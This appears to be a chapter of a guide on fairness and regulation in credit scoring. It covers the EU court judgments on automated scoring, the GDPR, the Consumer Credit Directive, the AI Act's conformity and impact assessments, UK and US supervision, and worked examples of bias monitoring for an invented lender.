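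For years, credit bureaus argued that this did not concern them, because they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation of how it had scored her, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but kept the variables and their weights secret.

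The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all applicants with a low enough score. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated it.

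The bureau therefore needs one of the three permissions, and the ban applies whether or not the person invokes it. German law was the obvious source of permission, but the referring court doubted that it was enough, because it regulated only the use of scores and not their calculation. Whether the bureau has made a decision depends largely on how "strongly" the bank relies on the score. If the bank's staff weigh the score together with payslips and bank statements, and regularly lend to people with low scores, the bureau can argue that it has not made a decision. If staff simply confirm what the score implies, the bureau probably has made one.

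### What a company has to explain

People subject to these automated decisions may also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good.

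The Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should disclose the applicant's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the bands it used. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the applicant could check the firm's answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

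The refused applicant in the example could therefore expect to learn that with 20% card use she would have scored 615 and passed. The American letter lists factors but may not meet the European standard, because the lender doesn't have to explain how it used them. A table of Shapley values might also fail, because few applicants could understand it.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that wants to protect a secret or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

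### Newer European rights, and a proposal to loosen Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions without real human involvement, so a bank can avoid it by having staff make the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap. Under its Article 18, if a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. Mortgage applicants have fewer rights, because the 2014 directive on mortgages requires the lender only to tell them if it used automated processing.

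| Right | When it applies | Whom the applicant asks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A computer alone made the decision, or a lender drew strongly on a bureau's score | The lender or the bureau | In force since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment involved automated processing; most consumer loans up to €100,000 | The lender | Since 20 November 2026, where the member state has passed its law |
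| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer based a decision on a high-risk system's output | The deployer | Probably of no use before 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but its start date is unclear. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. Digital Policy Alert records that legislators did set a date for a related duty in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they are using a high-risk system on them.

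Article 86 of the AI Act will add little for most borrowers, because it applies only where EU law does not already give the same right to an explanation. It may help mortgage applicants, whom the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover. It may not cover refusals based on a credit bureau's score, because it applies to decisions taken by the deployer. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the bureau as the deployer, but it is the bank that refuses the loan.

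Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU data law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) also criticised the shift. The proposal would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would settle an old dispute in lenders' favour.

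The member states seem unconvinced by the proposed change to Article 22, which an early compromise draft dropped, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Until then, Article 22 and the two judgments apply unchanged.

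### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Lenders no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to refuse someone automatically, and can rely on most of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The old limits still apply to special category data, so a model that uses health data needs explicit consent or a strong legal basis.

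In return, for significant decisions, lenders must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. When assessing whether involvement was meaningful, a lender must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. If an officer clicked "confirm" on every refusal, the refusals would still count as solely automated.

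Under these safeguards, the nurse who moved from India to Leeds could send the lender eight years of Indian card statements and ask for a person to assess them. The lender would have to consider the statements but could refuse her again.

British law has no general rule requiring lenders to list their main reasons for a refusal, as American lenders must, and the Act does not specify how much information they must give. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses consumer credit because of a credit bureau's information must tell the applicant so and identify the bureau. British courts may consider the Court of Justice's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but need not follow them, because both came after Brexit.

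The ICO's older guidance on automated decisions requires reviewers to have the authority and competence to change a decision, and to look at all the relevant data instead of just endorsing the result. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, sets out six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and the steps taken to make it fair. The ICO began revising its guidance after the 2025 Act and plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

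### Whether human reviewers correct unfair refusals

The most relevant test suggests that many people cannot spot a bad decision, although the European and British rules assume they can. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

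Ben Green and Yiling Chen had found similar problems in 2019, when they asked online participants to predict loan defaults with the help of an algorithm. The participants could not tell how accurate the algorithm was and did not rely on it less when it performed badly. Showing the score in different ways, including with an explanation, did not solve this. The participants were not loan officers, but the professionals in the Commission's experiment did little better.

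Both experiments tested people who saw the algorithm's advice before they decided. Reviewing a complaint is a different task, because the applicant has objected and may have sent new evidence. Britain's largest banks have run an appeals scheme for small businesses since 2011, and its independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, reported that the banks reversed about 40% of appealed refusals in the first year. A second look can therefore change many decisions, but the reversals don't show that the first decisions were discriminatory. Businesses that appeal also probably have stronger cases than those that don't.

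A reviewer also sees only one file at a time. The nurse's reviewer might notice her excellent Indian payment record, but could not tell from her file that the lender approves foreign applicants far less often than British ones. Even if the reviewer approves her, the 30-point deduction will still apply to the next newcomer.

Human reviews can widen the gap in approval rates between groups, because people who know their rights and write well are more likely to ask for one, and reviewers with discretion may favour some groups. A lender can check for both by recording who asks for a review and whose refusals it reverses, and comparing the rates by group. If most successful appeals involve the same variable, the lender should change the model.

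## Passing the AI Act's conformity assessment and impact assessment

From 2 December 2027, a company that brings a new credit-scoring system into use in the EU must first check it against a list of requirements, a step called the conformity assessment, and sign a declaration that the system complies. A lender must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts using the system.

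The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators rewrote parts of Articles 10, 11, 17 and 27 in July 2026 but did not change Articles 9, 12 to 15 or 26.

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU and plans to launch its model in January 2028. It built the model itself, so it is both provider and deployer. Group B is an ethnic minority, and the approval ratio is 0.71.

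### Managing risk and examining the data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. For a credit score, one risk is that the model underrates reliable payers in group B. Another is that staff use it for loans it was not tested on. The provider only has to address risks that better design or better information can reasonably reduce, so it is not responsible for the income gap between the groups.

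The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before testing, it must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. These thresholds, which the provider sets itself, are the closest the Act comes to limiting the gap between groups. A provider that lists discrimination as a risk but sets no threshold for it would struggle to explain how it tested for discrimination.

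Article 10 covers the training, validation and test data. The provider records where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, and what it assumes they measure. In credit scoring, one such assumption is that a borrower who falls 90 days behind is a bad payer. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The invented lender has a problem here because it has no repayment data on the applicants it refused.

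The provider must also examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination, so the provider of a mortgage model should probably examine its data by age, even though no EU equality directive covers age in mortgage lending. The new Article 4a allows a lender to use ethnicity data for this work. A lender that has no ethnicity data must treat that as a gap in its data and work out how to fill it.

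A weakness of Article 10 is that it regulates data sets and not models. The invented lender's search produced an alternative model with a ratio of 0.83, and that model and the original could have come from the same data. A lender could therefore meet every data-quality requirement and still choose the model with the larger gap. Only the rules on risk management and documentation apply to that choice.

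### The technical file, the logs and the instructions

Article 11 requires a technical file, and Annex IV lists its contents. The file explains the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. It includes dated and signed test reports, the metrics for accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts", and the system's accuracy for particular groups. A provider that compared two models and rejected the one with the smaller gap between groups would have to record this if it regarded the choice as a trade-off. The wording leaves some room to argue that a purely commercial choice is not a trade-off.

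The provider must keep the file for ten years. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. Since July 2026 this option has also covered "small mid-caps". Orrick describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many fintech lenders will qualify on turnover even if their loans push their balance sheet over the limit.

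Under Article 12, the system must log events automatically. The Act specifies what the log must contain for some biometric systems but not for credit scoring. A useful log would hold the model version, the inputs, the score and any change that staff made to the result. Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is too short for a score that predicts default over two years, because the lender would delete the inputs before it knew whether the prediction was right. But data protection law limits how long the lender can keep them.

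Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions stating the system's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions that make it less reliable and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. A vendor might write that its model suits unsecured loans of up to €10,000 and ranks applicants less accurately if their credit file is under two years old. A bank that buys the model could then ask those applicants for bank statements. A lender that builds its own model also has to write instructions, which its loan officers will read.

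### Human oversight and accuracy

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations. The Act does not require anyone to review each refusal before the lender sends it.

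Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment did not correct a discriminatory system. A provider that takes Article 14 seriously would test its reviewers, for example by giving them files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many errors they catch.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without setting a minimum. The provider must state the system's measured accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased results feed back into later training. The banks in the European Central Bank's workshops did not let their models learn in use, so this rule would not apply to them. But a bank runs the same risk if it refits its scorecard every year on borrowers the scorecard approved. Article 10 covers that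 case by requiring the provider to pay particular attention to biases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

### Quality management and what a bank can reuse

Article 17 requires a written quality management system with 13 parts, including procedures for testing, handling data and changing the AI system, and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. Banks already have much of this, and the Act lets them use it.

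| Duty | What a bank may reuse |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Compliance with financial rules on internal governance is enough, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents |
| Risk management (Article 9) | The bank may build it into its existing risk procedures |
| Technical file and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | The bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires |
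| Monitoring as a deployer (Article 26) | Compliance with financial rules on internal governance is enough |
| Data, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment and impact assessment | No exemption |

The quality management exemption depends on whether EU financial law regulates the company's internal governance. A bank qualifies, but a credit bureau or software vendor may not, and would then have to build the whole quality management system. The EU's amending regulation helps small vendors by letting all small and medium-sized companies, not just microenterprises, use a simplified system.

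The exemptions save paperwork where banks are strongest. A bank's validation team checks that a model ranks borrowers well and that its default estimates are accurate, because capital rules depend on both. Validation teams have paid less attention to bias, and the exemptions don't cover it.

The Act contains no checklist for inspectors, but its requirements suggest what a competent one would look for.

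| Article | Document | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk file and test plan | Whether the provider set its thresholds before it saw the results, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| 10 | Data records and examination for bias | How the provider dealt with refused applicants, whose repayment it never saw |
| 11 | Technical file | Which alternative models the provider rejected, and why |
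| 12 | Logs | Whether the provider can reproduce the score of an applicant whom the inspector picks |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Whether weak results for a group appear here as well as in the test reports |
| 14 | Assessment of oversight measures | How often reviewers overrule the model, and whether they have the authority to |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness reports | Whether the model in use still performs as the provider declared |
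| 17 | Quality management procedures | Whether staff followed them, and which manager answers for each |

### The assessment, the declaration and the register

Providers of credit-scoring systems follow the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control, which consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, examines the technical file to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after launch match the file. Annex VI does not require the people who carry out these checks to be independent of the people who built the model.

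The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own conformity, even if no harmonised standards exist, and its declaration has no expiry date. The rules for biometric systems are stricter. If a provider cannot rely on harmonised standards, it must go to a notified body, an independent certifier that a member state has approved. The notified body can demand the training data, run its own tests and refuse a certificate, and any certificate lasts at most four years.

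In 2021 the Commission proposed making the conformity assessment part of bank supervisors' reviews, but legislators dropped the idea, so a bank now follows the same procedure as a fintech.

After the checks, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies itself and the system, accepts sole responsibility, and lists any standards used. It must also state that the system complies with the AI Act and, if the system processes personal data, with data protection law. The declaration must be signed and include the signatory's name and job title. A credit bureau that had no valid permission for automated scoring after the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment could not truthfully sign it.

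The declaration of conformity does not have to mention equality law. Annex V requires it to cover other EU laws only if they also call for such a declaration, and the race and sex equality directives do not. A lender can therefore sign in good faith and still lose a discrimination case over the same model.

The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and machinery sold in the EU. For software, a digital mark that users can reach through the interface is enough. Few applicants will see it, because they don't use the lender's scoring software. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The public part of the database includes the instructions for use, so journalists and researchers can read any results by group that the provider puts in them. A private lender that buys a model doesn't have to register its use, so an applicant cannot look up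 which model her bank uses.

As with Article 86, legislators did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and registration, which on a literal reading have applied since 2 August 2026. This should have no practical effect on credit scoring before December 2027, when the rule that makes it high-risk starts to apply.

### Standards that are not ready

A harmonised standard helps a provider prove compliance only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which can happen some time after the standards body publishes the text. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described the status of the main standards in July 2026.

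| Subject | Article | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | National members had approved it, and publication was due in the summer |
| Risk management | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | 12 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | With the Commission, and public consultation due in September |
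| Bias | 10 | With the Commission, and public consultation due in September |

By early December, the quality management standard still appeared to be the only one out. Banks need it least, because their existing governance already covers most of Article 17. They most need the standards on bias and data quality, which are the furthest behind.

Paul, Weiss (2026) points out that the new date no longer depends on the standards, so lenders cannot count on another delay. If standards are late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Without either, a provider has to describe in its technical file how it met each requirement by other means. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers three months to use them before the new date.

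Bias testing takes longer than that. In IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), ISACA, an association of IT auditors, urged European banks to test their scoring systems now, because retraining a model and revising its data takes months. ISACA has a commercial interest, as it also recommends a method for assessing how well companies govern AI, but its reasoning about the timing is sound. A bank that waits for the bias standard before testing may have no time left to fix what it finds.

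### When a change means starting again

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a substantial modification, but it can avoid a repeat by describing future changes in the technical file. The invented lender might write that it will refit the model every year on the same variables and launch the new version only if AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy, stays above 0.75 and the approval ratio does not fall. A refit within those limits would not need a new assessment, but adding data on applicants' bank transactions would.

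The lender could use the same section of the file to plan for corrections. If it expects to keep searching for a fairer model, it can describe the search and the limits within which it will adopt the result. Without such a plan, the paperwork for a new assessment gives the lender another reason not to correct the gap. It is uncertain how much change such a plan can cover, but one that allowed unlimited changes would defeat the purpose of the rule.

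The exemption for systems already in use on 2 December 2027 covers deployers as well as providers, so a bank using an exempt model does not have to write an impact assessment either. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A state lending agency may fall under that deadline.

It is unclear how much change ends the exemption. The Act refers to "significant changes", and the amending regulation's recitals also describe a design that "remains unchanged". Cooley (2026) describes a design that stays materially the same, while Orrick refers to systems that companies substantially modify. A bank that refits its scorecard each year on the same variables can probably keep the exemption, but one that replaces the scorecard with a boosted model probably loses it. A bank that adds one variable or redraws a few bands cannot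 be sure whether it keeps the exemption.

If the invented lender launches its current model in 2027, it can keep using that model indefinitely without an assessment, but switching to the fairer model in 2028 would trigger all the duties at once. If it launches the fairer model before the deadline instead, that model is exempt. Lenders therefore have a year to replace an unfair model without taking on these duties. Equality law and the Consumer Credit Directive apply in either case.

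### What the lender owes as a deployer

A bank that buys its scoring model has fewer duties, most of them in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A bank that feeds a model built for salaried workers with applications from self-employed drivers would have trouble meeting this duty. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

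If a bank has reason to think the system poses a risk to fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. The Act does not specify how large a gap in approvals amounts to such a risk. A bank that gets an approval ratio of 0.71 from a vendor's model would be wise to ask the vendor about it and keep the answer.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

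Article 27 requires an impact assessment mainly from public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but in credit scoring and life and health insurance every deployer has to write one. The lender must finish it before first using the system, update it when the facts change, and send the results to the supervising authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. Here is how the invented lender might fill it in.

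| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the lender uses the system | Online personal loans of up to €10,000. The lender refuses applicants who score below 600 automatically, and an officer reviews any refusal that an applicant contests |
| Period and frequency of use | Daily from January 2028, for about 10,000 applications a year, with a full review every 12 months |
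| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, and in particular group B, women, older people, disabled people and recent migrants with short credit files |
| Specific risks of harm | The model refuses 52% of good payers in group B and 36% in group A. About 4% of approved borrowers default and may suffer lasting harm |
| Human oversight | Two trained officers who can reverse any refusal, and a monthly check of 100 refusals chosen at random |
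| What the lender will do if the harm occurs | If the approval ratio falls below a set figure, the credit director must explain it to the board within 30 days or return to the previous scorecard. Applicants can complain to a named office |

The figures for good payers could only be estimates, so the lender should give them as ranges.

Lenders also have to write a data protection impact assessment for large-scale scoring, and the two documents overlap. The Act originally said only that the new assessment should complement the data protection assessment, but the July 2026 amendments let a lender copy or refer to the relevant parts of it. A lender may also rely on its own earlier assessment of a similar use, or on one from the provider. However, the provider doesn't know the lender's cut-off or customers, so its assessment is a poor substitute for the third and fourth entries in the table.

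Under the article, the lender must describe the risks and say what it will do if they occur, but it does not have to prevent them, consult the people affected or publish the assessment. The authority receives the assessment but does not have to approve it. Unlike the data protection assessment, this one does not have to address whether the system is necessary and proportionate, which a court would decide in a discrimination case.

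The Commission's draft guidelines treat a credit bureau as the deployer of its own score, so a lender that simply refuses every applicant below a certain bureau score would not have to write an impact assessment.

### What the Act changes for a lender with a ratio of 0.71

The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the lender must first choose its own threshold, and that choice largely determines the result of the assessment.

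| Threshold that the lender might set | Current model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio of at least 0.80 | Fails (0.71) | Passes (0.83) |
| Approval ratio of at least 0.70 | Passes (0.71) | Passes (0.83) |
| Default rates of approved borrowers within 1 point | Passes (0 points) | Passes (0.4 points) |
| Approval rates of good payers within 10 points | Fails (16 points) | Passes (8 points) |

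A lender that wanted to keep its current model could choose the second or third threshold and defend either choice. Equal default rates, for example, are a standard check that a score means the same thing for each group. But an inspector could ask why the lender picked a measure on which its model does well, particularly if the test plan is dated after the test results.

Once the lender finds the gap, it must consider whether the gap reflects a bias likely to lead to prohibited discrimination and, if so, take measures against it. The reasoning is circular because an unintended gap is prohibited only if the lender cannot justify it, so a lender that believes its model is justified will conclude that there is no prohibited discrimination to correct. The other ground in Article 10, harm to fundamental rights, is broader and gives an inspector a better basis for objecting. Nobody has tested either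 ground in practice.

If the lender reasons carefully and writes everything down, it may launch the current model and keep the cut-off at 600. It may also charge group B more through a separate pricing model, which the draft guidelines leave outside the high-risk rules. It does not have to adopt the fairer model, although doing so would reduce its profit by only 2.2%.

The lender does lose the ability to remain unaware of the disparity. Its files would show a ratio of 0.71, an alternative with a ratio of 0.83, the cost of switching, and who decided against it. In a case under the race directive, the lender would have to prove that its model was necessary, and these files would make that much harder. This is probably the Act's largest effect on fairness in credit, but it depends on someone obtaining the files, and the Act gives refused applicants no right to see them.

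### The argument over self-assessment

The Commission gave its reasons for self-assessment in 2021. AI was changing quickly, expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop, and existing certifiers knew about product safety, a different kind of risk. The Commission thought checks by the provider, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, were a reasonable way to start.

The EU's data protection authorities disagreed, and in a joint opinion in June 2021 they asked for outside assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected the same year that providers would in practice follow harmonised standards written by private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Both concerns apply to credit scoring, where the company that profits from the model chooses the measure, sets the threshold, judges the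 remaining risk and signs the declaration, and the standard that might constrain those choices does not yet exist.

Experience with outside reviewers is mixed. Upstart's monitor proposed a fairer model that an internal team might never have suggested, but could not make the company adopt it. Certifiers can also miss fraud. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone until 2010. The provider would pay the notified body, which would face the same unanswered question of how large a gap is too large.

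The Commission's case is strongest for banks, whose supervisors already examine their models and can do so again after launch. It is weaker for credit bureaus and software vendors, many of which have no supervisor who knows their models. Hundreds of lenders may use the same model from one of these firms to decide applications, so a mistake affects more people. An outside assessment would also cost less per applicant for these firms than anywhere else.

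Article 43 lets the Commission move credit scoring from self-assessment to assessment by a notified body without a new act of the Parliament and the member states. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available, and either the Parliament or the member states can block the change. There may currently be no notified body able to assess credit scoring, because the amending regulation sorts these bodies into categories by the systems they may assess, and the only category for uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, is biometrics.

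## Monitoring, inspection and penalties

A credit model can pass every check at launch and still treat a group worse a year later, because applicants and the economy change and loan officers overrule the score. Usually only the lender can notice this early. US bank supervisors no longer look for unintended gaps between groups. British regulators have strong powers but do not appear to have used them over a credit model. The EU AI Act's duties on credit scoring do not start until December 2027.

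### What a lender has to watch

Lenders commonly track changes in the applicant pool with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into score bands and compare each band's share now with its share at launch:

PSI = Σ (nᵢ − lᵢ) × ln(nᵢ / lᵢ)

Here lᵢ is band i's share at launch and nᵢ is its share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 means the pool is stable, and a value above 0.25 means the lender should investigate the model.

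Suppose the invented lender starts advertising through a new app. Over the next year, the app brings in more people from group B with short credit files, while group A's scores stay the same.

| Score | All applicants, launch | All applicants, a year later | Group B, launch | Group B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 560 | 20% | 21% | 30% | 35% |
| 560–599 | 23.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
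| 600–639 | 26.5% | 25.5% | 25% | 20% |
| 640 or more | 30% | 29% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.002 for all applicants and 0.04 for group B alone, too low in either case to trigger an alert. Yet group B's approval rate has fallen from 42.5% to 32.5%, and the approval ratio from 0.71 to 0.54, so the lender has to track the ratio itself. In a quarter with 500 applicants from group B, chance would seldom move their approval rate by more than about 4 points, so a 10-point fall would stand out.

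If a model predicts default over two years, the lender needs two years to check it fully, and in the meantime has to rely on early signs such as a payment 30 days late in the first six months. The lender should compare predicted and actual defaults within each group. If the model predicted that 4% of group B's borrowers would default and only 2% did, it probably overestimates the group's risk, and the lender may be refusing people it would have approved with a better estimate.

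Lenders need to check staff overrides separately. Suppose 300 applicants from A and 100 from B score just below the cut-off, and loan officers approve 60 from A (20%) but only 5 from B (5%). Chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. The overall approval ratio would fall only from 0.71 to 0.70, so a lender that monitors only the ratio would miss the difference.

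### What American bank examiners still check

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide supervision of state-chartered banks. The CFPB checks compliance with ECOA at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and the other three agencies check it at smaller banks. Fintech lenders without a bank charter mostly answer to the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and the states.

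These agencies never examined every lender's model. In 2020 the OCC supervised over 1,000 banks with retail lending and carried out 63 of its annual fair lending examinations, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The OCC official Kevin Greenfield (2022) told Congress that the agency supervised banks' AI partly to make sure it did not lead to unfair treatment of consumers.

In July 2025 the OCC (2025) stopped examining banks for disparate impact, citing Trump's Executive Order 14281. Its examiners may no longer ask for a bank's own analysis of its disparate impact risk, and the OCC has crossed out the references to disparate impact in their handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). Examiners still search mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment and act on what they find. The FDIC (2026) also dropped disparate impact from its fair lending analysis in 2025, and it now examines small banks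 less often for compliance with consumer law.

An examiner could therefore still object to the loan officers' overrides, because the officers treated people with similar scores differently. The examiner would not pursue the approval ratio of 0.71, even for mortgages, where the Fair Housing Act still covers unintended effects.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

Bank supervisors also examine models because a bad model can lose a bank money. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance, and no document specific to credit scoring replaced it.

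The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A loan officer can apply a scorecard with simple addition, but its points come from a statistical model, so the guidance probably covers it. The guidance certainly covers a boosted model, but it does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

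Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the new guidance with the 2011 version, which told banks to review each model at least once a year, have the board or its delegates approve their policies annually, and get evidence from vendors of how they developed their models. The new guidance has no fixed schedule. For a vendor's model, it recommends that the bank understand the model, monitor it and analyse its results, while accepting that the vendor may keep parts of it secret.

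A bank now decides how closely to monitor a model based on its purpose and the size of the business that depends on it. This is a sensible way to protect the bank but a poor guide to who gets hurt. A model for small loans may decide thousands of applications a year and still be immaterial to a large bank's balance sheet. When a model refuses reliable people from group B, the bank forgoes a little profit but has no bad loans to record, so the error doesn't appear in its losses.

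The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", which could help a bank find such errors. Objective experts question a model from its development through to its monitoring and can get it changed. The guidance also recommends looking at the combined risk of models that rely on the same data. If a bank uses the same bureau records to approve loans, set prices and raise credit limits, an error in those records can hurt a customer in all three decisions.

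The OCC states that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance therefore gives diligent banks a useful description of good practice but puts little pressure on careless ones.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The name follows an executive order by Trump. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what the law already called AI, plus the technology's promise and growing capabilities, so the term can cover ordinary credit models.

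In practice the framework matters most for generative and agentic systems, such as a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends a decision. For other models, such as a bank's boosted scoring model, a footnote refers examiners back to the April principles.

The framework has 16 components, on subjects such as data, human oversight, vendors and testing. The OCC tells examiners that banks may rank systems by the consequences of failure, the authority they have and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. It says a simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a plain scorecard that automatically refuses applicants deserves more attention than a chatbot that helps staff write emails.

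According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position on compliance is that the technology does not change a bank's legal duties but can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The law firm's summary of the compliance component does not mention fair lending. It says monitoring should cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. Examiners decide whether a widening gap between groups would count as such an event, and they have instructions not to look for disparate impact.

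The framework also creates no duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made three main objections to the framework in November, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (atomtabloid, 2026).

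- The OCC does not deal with the risk that a model refuses creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending.
- The OCC leaves out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.
- The OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

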